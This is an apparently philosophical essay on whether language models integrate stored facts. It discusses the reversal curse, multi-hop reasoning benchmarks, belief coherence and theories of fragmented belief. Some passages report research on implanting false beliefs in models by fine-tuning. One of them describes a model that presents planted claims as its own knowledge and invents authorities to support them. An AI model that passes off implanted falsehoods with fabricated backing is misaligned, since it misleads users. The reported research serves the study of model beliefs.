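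However, nothing entails that Munich's animal is the crab, because a novelist could assign the emblems in any way. Mehri and Schütze call this statistical generalization and distinguish it from entailment. In their example, someone who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French is probably, but not necessarily, a native speaker of French. Their results show which stored facts help a model extend a pattern, but not which facts support the step from "A is B" to "B is A" or any other inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are.

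### A stored fact that a question doesn't reach

A model may also fail to recall a fact it was taught because the question has an unfamiliar form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 capitals only in plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other also saw each of these facts in four more forms, including a short entry ("Capital of A: B.") and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies saw the same 1,000 new capitals, only in plain statements. The table shows how often each copy then gave the right answer for a sample of the new countries.

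| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Judging by the first row, both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, so the large differences in the other rows must come from the first stage, when neither copy had seen these countries. Four times as much training in the second stage left the score in the last row at zero. Even first-stage training on wrong capitals raised it to 63.9%, and training on currencies raised it to 90.0%, so a way of answering carried over, rather than any particular fact.

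The researchers traced the failure to the network's activity at the last token before the answer. When they gave the statements-only copy the prompt "- Capital of X:" and replaced this activity with the activity from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Activity from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy on the plain statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. The fact was already in the weights, but the form of the prompt determined whether the model could produce it.

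This can't explain the reversal curse, because the models trained on invented celebrities could answer questions in new wordings if the order stayed the same. But it does make other failures harder to interpret. If a model doesn't give a consequence of a new fact, it may not have learned the connection, or it may have learned it but not use it when asked in that form. Jang and colleagues worked with small models and simple facts, and they expect the effect to depend on what a model has already learned about different forms of question in pre-training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, got 60.3% with the list form after training on statements alone.

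### The conditions for spread

A new fact spreads most reliably when it is in the model's context, or when training has also supplied its consequences. Otherwise, several other conditions seem to help, including a large and varied set of training texts. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a false claim typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more.

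It also helps if the claim fits what the model has already learned. The probability that a model assigned to a false claim before training predicted how well the training would work, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures (r² ≈ 0.6). Most ripple tests replace a truth with a falsehood in a single edit, so they meet neither condition. Their low scores are good evidence about that kind of edit, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model learns a plausible fact from many texts.

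Plausibility isn't enough to make an isolated fact spread to its consequences, though. Nothing in a model's pre-training contradicts the claim that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", yet accuracy on the reverse questions stayed at zero even after training on thousands of documents about such people. In the hierarchy, each fact had neighbouring facts that gave the model other ways to reach the answer. Mehri and Schütze's results suggest that such neighbours help most when the model has a simple representation of what they have in common.

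Each of these conditions can help a model answer correctly without logical inference. Varied documents may contain the consequence, and the model may reach it by association from neighbouring facts. The experiments are therefore evidence that facts in a model's weights don't always stay isolated, but they don't show that a model draws the consequences because they follow from the new fact.

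## How well models combine the facts that pretraining taught them

Edited and invented facts usually enter a model with little related information, whereas pretraining data mentions Steven Spielberg in many texts, alongside his films, relatives and awards. If any of a model's facts are well connected, those learned in pretraining should be. GPT-J's results on MQuAKE give some reason to doubt that they are. Before any edit, it answered only about 40% of the questions, although it could recall every fact they needed.

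### Chains of known facts

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two steps, or hops, one from the film to its director and one from the director to a year. Researchers call the director, whom the question describes but doesn't name, the bridge entity. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested three leading open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on questions of up to six hops, with written reasoning switched off. They built the questions from Wikidata, using 30 relations that each have a single right answer, such as director, father and birth year.

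When the facts had to come from their weights, the models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though each model was tested only on questions whose single-fact parts it could answer separately. When the prompt stated the facts, the models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. On longer chains, Kimi's score fell to 81% at four hops and 29% at six, by which point the other two models did no better than chance.

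A model can get such a question right without following the chain, so the researchers design the prompt to block several shortcuts. They give every entity an invented name, because the model could otherwise recall Spielberg's birth year from its weights. They also add sixteen decoy chains with the same relations, so that the model can't simply repeat the only year in the prompt. With seventeen films, their directors and the directors' birth years listed, a model that picks a year at random will be right about 6% of the time.

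Tests that rely on facts stored in a model's weights can't use invented names, so for these tests the researchers screened the chains of facts. They removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two non-adjacent entities, because a model might have stored that link as a separate fact. They also removed chains in which one entity's name reveals a later one, as "University of Glasgow" reveals "Glasgow".

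This screening may miss some shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model trained on text where Johansson's name often appears near "United States" may answer correctly without working out the year. The paper excludes questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training, which is a stricter test than checking that Wikidata has no link between them. So the 37% to 64% may be too high.

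Having the facts in context doesn't guarantee a model can combine them, either. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The same three models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This is harder than following a chain, because each point has about three neighbours and the model has to rule out any that are only one step away. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models a puzzle of seven short sentences, with three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Guessing would score 33%. Eight-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text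 came first. The perfect two-hop scores in ImplicitHop presumably depend on much more training than these transformers had.

### What one pass can do

To choose its next token, a transformer runs the text through its layers once, from bottom to top. To answer the question about *Jaws* in one pass, it must look up the director and then his birth year. Suppose it stores Spielberg's birth year in layer 10 and the fact that he directed *Jaws* in layer 20. The pass will already have gone through layer 10 by the time the model identifies Spielberg. In its survey of earlier work, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models correctly retrieve the bridge entity (Spielberg, in this example) but their higher layers often fail to use it.

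Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, two of them would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, four facts would be in order one time in 24, or about 4%. These numbers are not far from ImplicitHop's, but Balesni and colleagues' direct test of storage order shows that it can't be the whole explanation.

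In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. On the other 243 pairs, the models could recall each fact but answered the two-hop questions no better than chance unless they could write out the steps. It didn't help to force Llama to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, or to add training that pushed a middle layer to represent the bridge entity (Hay, in this example).

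The same models did much better when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. This is good evidence that a model can combine two separately learned facts in a single forward pass. It also suggests that facts from pre-training are easier to combine with other facts than those from fine-tuning, perhaps because the network stores a familiar fact in several places.

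Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the kind of pre-training that makes this possible. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97% of single facts but could give the birthday of someone's friend only about 1% of the time. The researchers then added texts that combined two facts, but for only some of the people. With the best mixture, accuracy on new questions rose to 76% for those people but stayed at about 1% for the others, even though the model could still recall 82% of the single facts about the others.

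Texts that gave the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend were useful, but texts that also named the friend didn't help by themselves. The useful texts already state the answer, so the models may have memorised the combined facts one by one. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. If larger models work similarly, some of their success with real facts comes from combinations that people have already written down.

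Some recent models outside ImplicitHop do better in a single pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions whose parts seldom occur together, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. At three hops the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and at four hops every model was at or near chance. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround and allows a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.)

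Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Four of the prompts describe a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each of the four identifies the capital in a more roundabout way than the last.

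| How the prompt identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts at each prompt, and Subramani picked these examples because they were instructive. Still, the last two rows differ only in a fact that Astra can surely recall, and accuracy fell by two-thirds. The limit seems to be on the number of hops in the chain, and it has risen from about two or three to four or five within a few models.

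### Writing the steps down

If a model is allowed to first write that the director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg, the name becomes part of its context. In the next pass, the name enters at the lowest layer and goes through every layer that might hold a fact about Spielberg, so the model has only a one-hop question left to answer.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence for this account. Zhang and Chen tested small networks on two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. Ordinary transformers answered almost none of them. The researchers then built networks that run through their layers twice and pass the bridge entity into the second run as a token embedding, much as if the network had written the name and read it back. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only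 the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the networks improved and then got worse, although they could still recall both facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a simpler case in 2023. Their models could state a number they had learned about a person, but did poorly when asked whether it was even or odd unless they wrote the number down first, both in training and in the test. So a model can be able to state a fact without being able to use it as a premise. Writing the fact down helps because the model can then draw any inference from it that it could draw from a sentence in its prompt.

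Models can also learn to combine facts more deliberately. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, including the category hierarchy that Lampinen and colleagues had used. They then trained it to reason at length about these facts, rewarding correct answers. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the fine-tuning texts in its context. It did nearly as well on a second set of facts, which it had never practised reasoning about. By contrast, adding ready-made inferences to the training data did not improve results on the second set.

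Reversals were the exception. Each step of a two-hop question starts from something already in the text and goes in a direction the model has learned. A question about who directed "A Journey Through Time" has no such step, since the model learned to get from Daphne Barrington to the film and the text doesn't mention Barrington. Writing down her name would help, but the model can't recall it. It can only guess a name, recall what that person directed, and check whether it matches the film in the question.

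Chaudhry and colleagues found that their model learned to guess and check. It scored well above chance on the invented celebrities, but well below a model given the facts in context, partly because it often checked its guesses wrongly. The researchers had to train the model to produce names from the dataset at random before it could guess. The model did much better on reversals in the hierarchy when other facts let it reach the answer by forward steps.

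Real facts usually offer an indirect route to the answer, or at least some clues, which helps explain why Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning nearly closes GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions. They also report that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of facts it hadn't encoded.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated how reasoning can help a model recall a single fact, when there is nothing to combine. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the words. Greenblatt saw a similar effect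 with two-hop questions, where counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60%. But filler never helped Gemini 2.5 Flash as much as real reasoning did. Most of the remaining benefit came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. When the researchers put a short list of these facts in the prompt and switched reasoning off, the model kept most of its gains.

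The same mechanism can spread errors, because a model can use a written premise in new inferences whether or not it is true. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual claims in the model's reasoning and found that a false claim made a false answer substantially more likely.

Models may be able to make better use of this route. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step raised their scores on factual questions, by a little over one point for GPT-OSS-20B, but not on mathematics. This is probably because developers have trained these models much more to reason about mathematics than to search their own memory.

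A test with reasoning switched off measures what a model can infer in a single pass through its weights. A model that writes before it answers can use its own conclusions as premises, so a chain of six facts may not be much of an obstacle. ImplicitHop's low scores are therefore good evidence that the links among stored facts are patchy, but a poor guide to what a current chatbot can work out when asked. The scores matter more for consequences that nobody asks about, because unless something leads the model to write the premise down, it has to reach the conclusion in a single pass or not at all. Working something out in writing also doesn't change the model's weights, so it will have to work it out again in the next conversation.

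### Coherence without edits

Besides combining facts, another sign of integration is whether an unedited model's judgments are consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, and several posed the same decision in different words. For example, testing when the probability of disease exceeds one-third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, or to taking a bet that wins two points or loses one.

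The researchers supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z),

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)) and β_j is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions depended more on the wording.

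This coherence is real but limited, because all sixteen answers concern the same unknown and the prompt contains the information about the patient. A model could do well here and still fail to connect two facts in its weights.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models write five different pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a model partly forms the belief that guides its answers as it writes, and two conversations with the same weights can end in different beliefs.

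In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied stored knowledge by training probes on the activity of twelve open models. The probes estimated how likely each model takes a statement to be true, false or neither, both for plain statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". On the theory of conditionals they adopt, "Given x, P" is true only if P is true. So if a model gives "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.90, it shouldn't give 0.93 to "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway".

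At most 0.21% of the measured pairs satisfied all the coherence conditions exactly. But the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities was small, typically 0.015 per probability for city locations, 0.052 for medicine uses and 0.062 for word meanings.

These distances may overstate how well the models connect facts. The conditions apply to any two statements, however unrelated, so they don't test whether a model treats "Oslo is in Norway" as ruling out "Oslo is in Sweden". The researchers also trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow the same theory, so some of the coherence may come from the probe.

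The main measure, stability, concerns a belief's relation to the other statements that the model doesn't reject. It is the share of those statements that leave the belief's probability above a threshold when the model takes them as given. Stability averaged 0.88 for cities and just over 0.7 for the other two areas. When users challenged pairs of equally probable beliefs, the model's confidence in the less stable one changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

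Stability showed no consistent relation to size among the models Dies and colleagues tested. This need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's result, because size isn't the same as capability and the two studies measured different things. Dies and colleagues' models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came out between early 2024 and early 2025, while Smolin and Wilder's ranged up to GPT-5.6. More capable models seem to answer more consistently about a single question, but it is much less clear that their separate beliefs support one another better.

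### Beliefs with consistent neighbours

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model is less easily misled about a fact when it also knows related facts. Their pilot study used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the prompt included misleading material, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Palis.

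For the main study, the researchers paired each of 2,000 facts with roughly eight related facts, called neighbours, such as other facts about Viana's career. A fact's score is the model's accuracy on the fact itself multiplied by the geometric mean of its accuracy on the neighbours. If the model always gets the fact right and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Among the facts that the models answered with perfect consistency, the researchers then compared the top 35% by score with the bottom 35%. The table shows how far accuracy fell when other speakers in the prompt interfered.

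| Model | Low-scoring facts | High-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 | 28.3% | 18.7% |

The difference between the two groups showed no clear trend across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Written reasoning had mixed effects, and for Qwen2.5 it increased the loss on low-scoring facts from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking a model to reconsider its first answer was more reliable, and reduced the loss for Qwen3 from 28.8% to 16.0%. A fact that looks insecure in one answer may therefore be less insecure over a longer exchange.

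Xu and colleagues take these results to show that robust beliefs are structured. That is plausible, but familiarity could explain much of the pattern. A model trained on a lot of text about Viana will learn more of the neighbouring facts and be harder to mislead about this one, even if it stores each fact separately. A more telling test would be to remove or edit the neighbouring facts in a model and see whether its belief about Viana becomes easier to change.

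Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep giving the same answer to a question in many different contexts, some related to the fact and some noise. On 100 newly taught facts, accuracy under interference rose to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. But this training rewards the model for keeping its answer whatever the context contains, and they acknowledge that it could also make a false belief harder to correct. A model that has integrated a belief well should keep it when a crowd merely repeats the wrong name, but revise it when related facts count against it.

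## Do failed inferences show that the roles are fragmentary?

Models often can't reverse a fact they have learned, carry an edit through to its consequences, or combine two facts that they can recall separately. It takes an argument to get from these failures to a conclusion about inferential roles. It might go as follows:

1. An expression's inferential role in a system consists of the inferences to and from sentences containing it that the system is disposed to make.
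2. If the role is integrated, a system that accepts a claim containing the expression also accepts the claim's obvious consequences, and gives them up along with the claim unless it has other grounds for them.
3. Language models accept many claims without accepting their obvious consequences.
4. Therefore, the roles of the expressions in those claims are fragmentary.

The argument's premises are less secure than its logic. Premises 2 and 3 do imply that the roles aren't integrated, and since models draw some of the inferences that belong together, "fragmentary" would then be the right word.

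### Dispositions, obviousness and acceptance

Premise 1 takes roles descriptively. On the normative reading, a missing inference is the speaker's mistake and leaves the role unchanged, so it wouldn't show that the role is fragmentary. But a disposition can be present without showing itself. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking when someone drops it. A model that can reverse a sentence in its prompt but not one it learned in training might be like the packed glass, or it might have no disposition to reverse stored facts.

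It seems too generous to count only inferences from sentences under consideration, which would make most of the models' failures irrelevant. Nobody consciously infers anything from a sentence that hasn't come to mind, but much of the value of a belief lies in its coming to mind when it matters. A person who had to be reminded of every belief before using it would be a poor thinker, even if their logic was good.

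The word "obvious" in premise 2 can be read in two ways, and both cause difficulty. If it means that a thinker draws the consequence on considering the claim, then reversals are obvious to current models, which draw them from sentences in context, and the reversal curse gives premise 3 no support. If it means that the consequence follows by one simple rule, then people also miss obvious consequences. Most readers have to think when Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt", although they have long known how to spell "dreamt". A more defensible premise would require a thinker with an integrated role to draw most of the simple consequences most of the time. But integration would then be a matter of degree, and a few failures would be weak evidence that a role is fragmentary.

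Premise 3 depends on what it takes to accept a claim. Mrs. T could say that McKinley had been assassinated but not whether he was dead, and nearly everyone Stich asked denied that she still believed he had been assassinated. If accepting a claim requires accepting its main consequences, a model that misses them hasn't accepted the claim, and premise 3 can never be true of those consequences. The argument needs a weaker notion of acceptance, such as giving the right answer to a range of direct questions. This is reasonable, but it counts some parroting as acceptance.

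### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose a model has trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and can't say who directed the film. At least four things could be wrong:

- Training never formed a link from the film to Barrington.
- The link exists, but the question doesn't reach it.
- The model never accepted the sentence.
- The model has the general rule that if A is B then B is A, but can't apply it to a premise stored in its weights.

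For the invented celebrities, the evidence favours a missing link. Training on the forward sentence made the right name no more probable than a random one. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found no reversal unless training had made the model predict the first entity, even though most of the other facts in the training data appeared in both orders. The model still contains the information, however, since a researcher can find the director by checking which name makes the film's title most likely.

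Other inferences may fail because the model can't retrieve a link it has stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Given the preceding text of the article, Gemini 3 Pro could complete 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. But when asked about the facts it could complete and answering without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Rare facts are therefore often in the weights but hard to retrieve, even when the question requires no inference.

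*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* similarly distinguishes, for edits, between whether a reverse answer is available and whether it is reachable from a question. But "available" there means only that the architecture could represent the answer. The paper's editing method makes the answer reachable by installing keys from both sides of the statement, which may create a link that did not exist before.

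It is a serious possibility that edited models fail to draw inferences from a claim because they never accepted it. Slocum and colleagues report that direct edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of a false claim without producing a coherent belief. This explanation is less likely for the celebrities, since they are invented and nothing a model has learned contradicts the facts about them. The explanation can also be circular. Slocum and colleagues treat the use of a claim in related tasks as one sign that a model believes it, so saying that a model doesn't believe a claim doesn't explain why it fails to use it, unless there is some other sign of disbelief, such as giving up the claim under challenge.

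A model can also draw consequences from a claim it doesn't accept. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims in a marked part of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before any fine-tuning, when the model went along with a claim, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of other false claims, with each claim in the marked part of the prompt before its document. The fine-tuned model often treated new claims as its own knowledge, and even invented authorities to support them.

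Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief inside the model using a Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in a middle layer into the words it makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. When the claim was false, these words were prominent in the ordinary model, but in the fine-tuned model they were no more prominent than when it recalled true facts. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary model was processing answers that the fine-tuned one had written, though the results were similar for the prompt alone. Falsity words are also a crude measure of disbelief. Still, the results suggest that the ordinary model can reason from a claim without taking it to be true, as people do with a supposition.

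Success in context is therefore weak evidence of acceptance but good evidence that a model has the rule. If a model can reverse the sentence about Barrington when that sentence is in the prompt, its weights already contain everything the inference needs except a way to retrieve the stored premise.

One possible objection is that Berglund and colleagues' prompts included worked examples, which may have taught the models the rule during the test. Another is that a model can sometimes succeed by copying the only name it sees. Detkov and colleagues' two-hop tests are less open to the second objection, because the models succeeded despite decoys that made copying nearly useless. To test reversal, a researcher could mix identities with sentences such as "Tom admires Mary". A model with the right rule would reverse the identities but not conclude that Mary admires Tom.

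These explanations are compatible. A missing link would do little harm if the model could work out the reverse answer from the forward fact. The reversal curse in its pure form therefore probably requires both a missing link and an inability to apply the rule to the stored premise. Retrieval problems probably explain more of the failures with real facts in large models, and when facts are edited, the editing method also does damage.

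The argument depends on which explanation is right. If the model never accepted the sentence, premise 3 is false for that case. If the link exists but the question doesn't trigger it, the model may be like the packed glass. If the model has the rule but can't retrieve the premise, it may understand "is" perfectly well, and the gap is in what it can do with one stored fact.

### Rare names and common words

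Even a genuine failure of inference doesn't show which expression has the fragmentary role. When a model can't identify who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the expression with the fragmentary role could be "composer", "is", the title or the name "Uriah Hawthorne".

The name is the expression most likely to have a fragmentary role. "Uriah Hawthorne" appears in the training data only in paraphrases of one sentence, always in the same order. Its connection with "Abyssal Melodies" makes up nearly all of the name's role, so a model that can use the connection in only one direction is missing a large part of that role. "Composer" appears in an enormous number of texts, before and after names, in questions, lists, biographies and jokes, so one more sentence that the model can't reverse makes hardly any difference to that word's role.

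The evidence on "father" supports the same conclusion. After training on "A is the father of B", Zhu, Liu and colleagues' small models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with B, even for families they had never seen described with "son". They did much worse when the question reversed the order of the names. So the models had learned how "father" and "son" are related but lacked a way to get from the second name back to the first. GPT-4 named a child for a third of the celebrities' parents it was asked about. That would be surprising if its role for "mother" included no inference from parent to child, though its training data may have contained those facts in both orders.

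An opponent could reply that a word's role has to extend to new cases. Suppose a child used "mother" correctly of families the child knew well but, when told who someone's mother was in a new family, could never name that mother's child. We might well suspect that the child had memorised a list. The reversal curse is a similarly general failure, since it appeared with virtually every new fact that a model had learned in one order.

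Models succeed with new names in context, which weakens this reply. What they have learned about "mother" must be general enough to cover people they have never heard of. Similarly, if the hypothetical child answered correctly whenever someone repeated the relevant sentence, most people would blame the child's memory for the other failures.

The most troubling evidence about a common word concerns "not". After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also became more likely to say that he was *not* a citizen of Syria. The rarity of a name can't explain this result, but the edit might, because it made "Syria" more likely after almost anything about DiCaprio. We would need to find similar contradictions among unedited facts to show that the role of "not" itself is defective.

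### How much integration a thinker needs

Stich sets a demanding standard for beliefs, which he says are "inferentially promiscuous". Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. By contrast, a state that stores a rule of grammar is inferentially isolated, and the person who has it can't report it either.

In one of Stich's examples, men looked at two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge the pupils. They found the retouched one more attractive but couldn't say why. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils, but a man who also believed that the earlobes were larger in that photograph would not have concluded that several features were larger. If asked about the pupils, he might have noticed the difference, but Stich is inclined to say that he would then have formed a new belief, and had not held it all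 along.

A model's stored fact about Barrington seems to fall somewhere between a belief and such a state. The model can report the fact when asked about Barrington, and once it has written the fact down, it can combine it with anything else in its context. Until then, it infers very little from the fact. Following Stich's account of the photographs, one might say the model forms a belief each time it writes the fact down. But Elga and Rayo object to a similar account of Jack, who can recall Beatrice Ogden's apartment from her name but not her name from the apartment. If Jack acquires the belief only when someone asks the right question, something in his earlier state of mind must still explain why he can answer so easily.

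Stich's standard may also be too high for people. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words are less sophisticated than they seem and meet this sort of criterion imperfectly. In his work on minimal rationality in the 1980s, Christopher Cherniak argued that a thinker must draw some of the sound inferences that seem useful, but can't be expected to draw them all, because no finite mind could. Using a truth table to check 100 independent beliefs for consistency would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰.

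Language models easily meet the standard if drawing some sound inferences is enough. A missing reversal is harder to excuse as too much work, because swapping the two sides of an identity takes almost none. But the model must first find the premise, which can take much more. A model that can recall films only from their directors would have to go through every director it knows to find who directed a given film, just as someone with an ordinary phone book would have to read through the pages to find whose number they had.

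*Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also by Elga and Rayo, proposes a standard between these two. It represents a single state of mind by several sets of degrees of belief, one for each kind of choice the person might face. The sets need not all agree, but as the person's attention shifts, successive batches of "obvious" logical information must become available. Models come fairly close to this standard when they can write before they answer, since each sentence makes its simple consequences easier to reach. They do much worse when they must answer immediately.

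The best-known example of divided belief comes from David Lewis, who recalls in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At most two of these beliefs can be true. Lewis proposes that they belonged to overlapping fragments that guided his behaviour in different situations. One fragment included the belief about the street, another included the one about the railroad, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment included all three, so Lewis never believed the contradiction.

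On this view, an inference can fail when its premises are in different fragments. This describes well a model that can recall who directed *Jaws* and when Spielberg was born but can't combine the two facts. It doesn't fit the reversal curse, because "B is A" follows from the single premise "A is B", and Lewis is inclined to think that each fragment contains everything that follows from it. A fragment that contains the sentence about Barrington should therefore also contain its reverse.

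Elga and Rayo's version can handle reversal because it divides information by the purposes for which a thinker can use it. They represent this in an access table, which lists conditions and the information available in each. For a model fine-tuned on the sentence about Barrington, the table might look like this:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| The question gives the name and asks for the film | Barrington directed the film |
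| The question gives the film and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |
| The question gives the film and four names | Usually, that Barrington directed the film |
| The sentence is in the prompt, and the question asks for the name | Barrington directed the film |

Whether the model believes that Barrington directed the film depends on how one reads such a table. Elga and Rayo quote Robert Stalnaker's 1984 view that a person believes something if any one of their belief states entails it. Under the corresponding rule for tables, the first row would be enough. Elga and Rayo reject that rule and ask whether the table as a whole predicts enough of what people would regard as characteristic of the belief. Some cases have no clear answer. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely assert that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if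 they assumed otherwise. He holds that it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. The fine-tuned model may be another in-between case.

A table like this explains little if it needs a new row for every question. Elga and Rayo recognise this problem, and it is worse for language models, since a slight change in the form of a prompt can determine whether a small model retrieves a fact at all. Norby objects more generally, in *Against fragmentation*, that fragments, as philosophers commonly talk about them, don't correspond to anything psychological. Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic. He agrees that someone who overlooks an easy checkmate has trouble accessing what they know, rather than being ignorant, but he still calls fragmentation a crude simplification.

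These objections are easier to answer for models than for people, because researchers can inspect and alter a model's weights. Where they have found that two directions of recall use separate weights, that separation physically explains the first two rows of the table. But calling the weights fragments adds only a convenient label to that explanation.

### Word pairs in human memory

Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name is fictional, but psychologists have tested for something similar by teaching people pairs of words. One theory is that a person who learns the pair A–B forms two separate links, from A to B and from B to A. The other is that the person forms a single association that works equally well in both directions.

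Kahana, in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), describes a simple mathematical memory that has the reversal curse by construction. Let the vectors a and b, of length 1 and at right angles to each other, represent the two words, and let learning the pair add the matrix baᵀ to memory. Presenting A gives (baᵀ)a = b(aᵀa) = b, so A brings back B. Presenting B gives (baᵀ)b = b(aᵀb) = 0, so B brings back nothing. For recall in both directions, the memory has to store

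γ₁baᵀ + γ₂abᵀ,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the strengths of the two directions. The two theories differ over whether these strengths vary independently or always go together.

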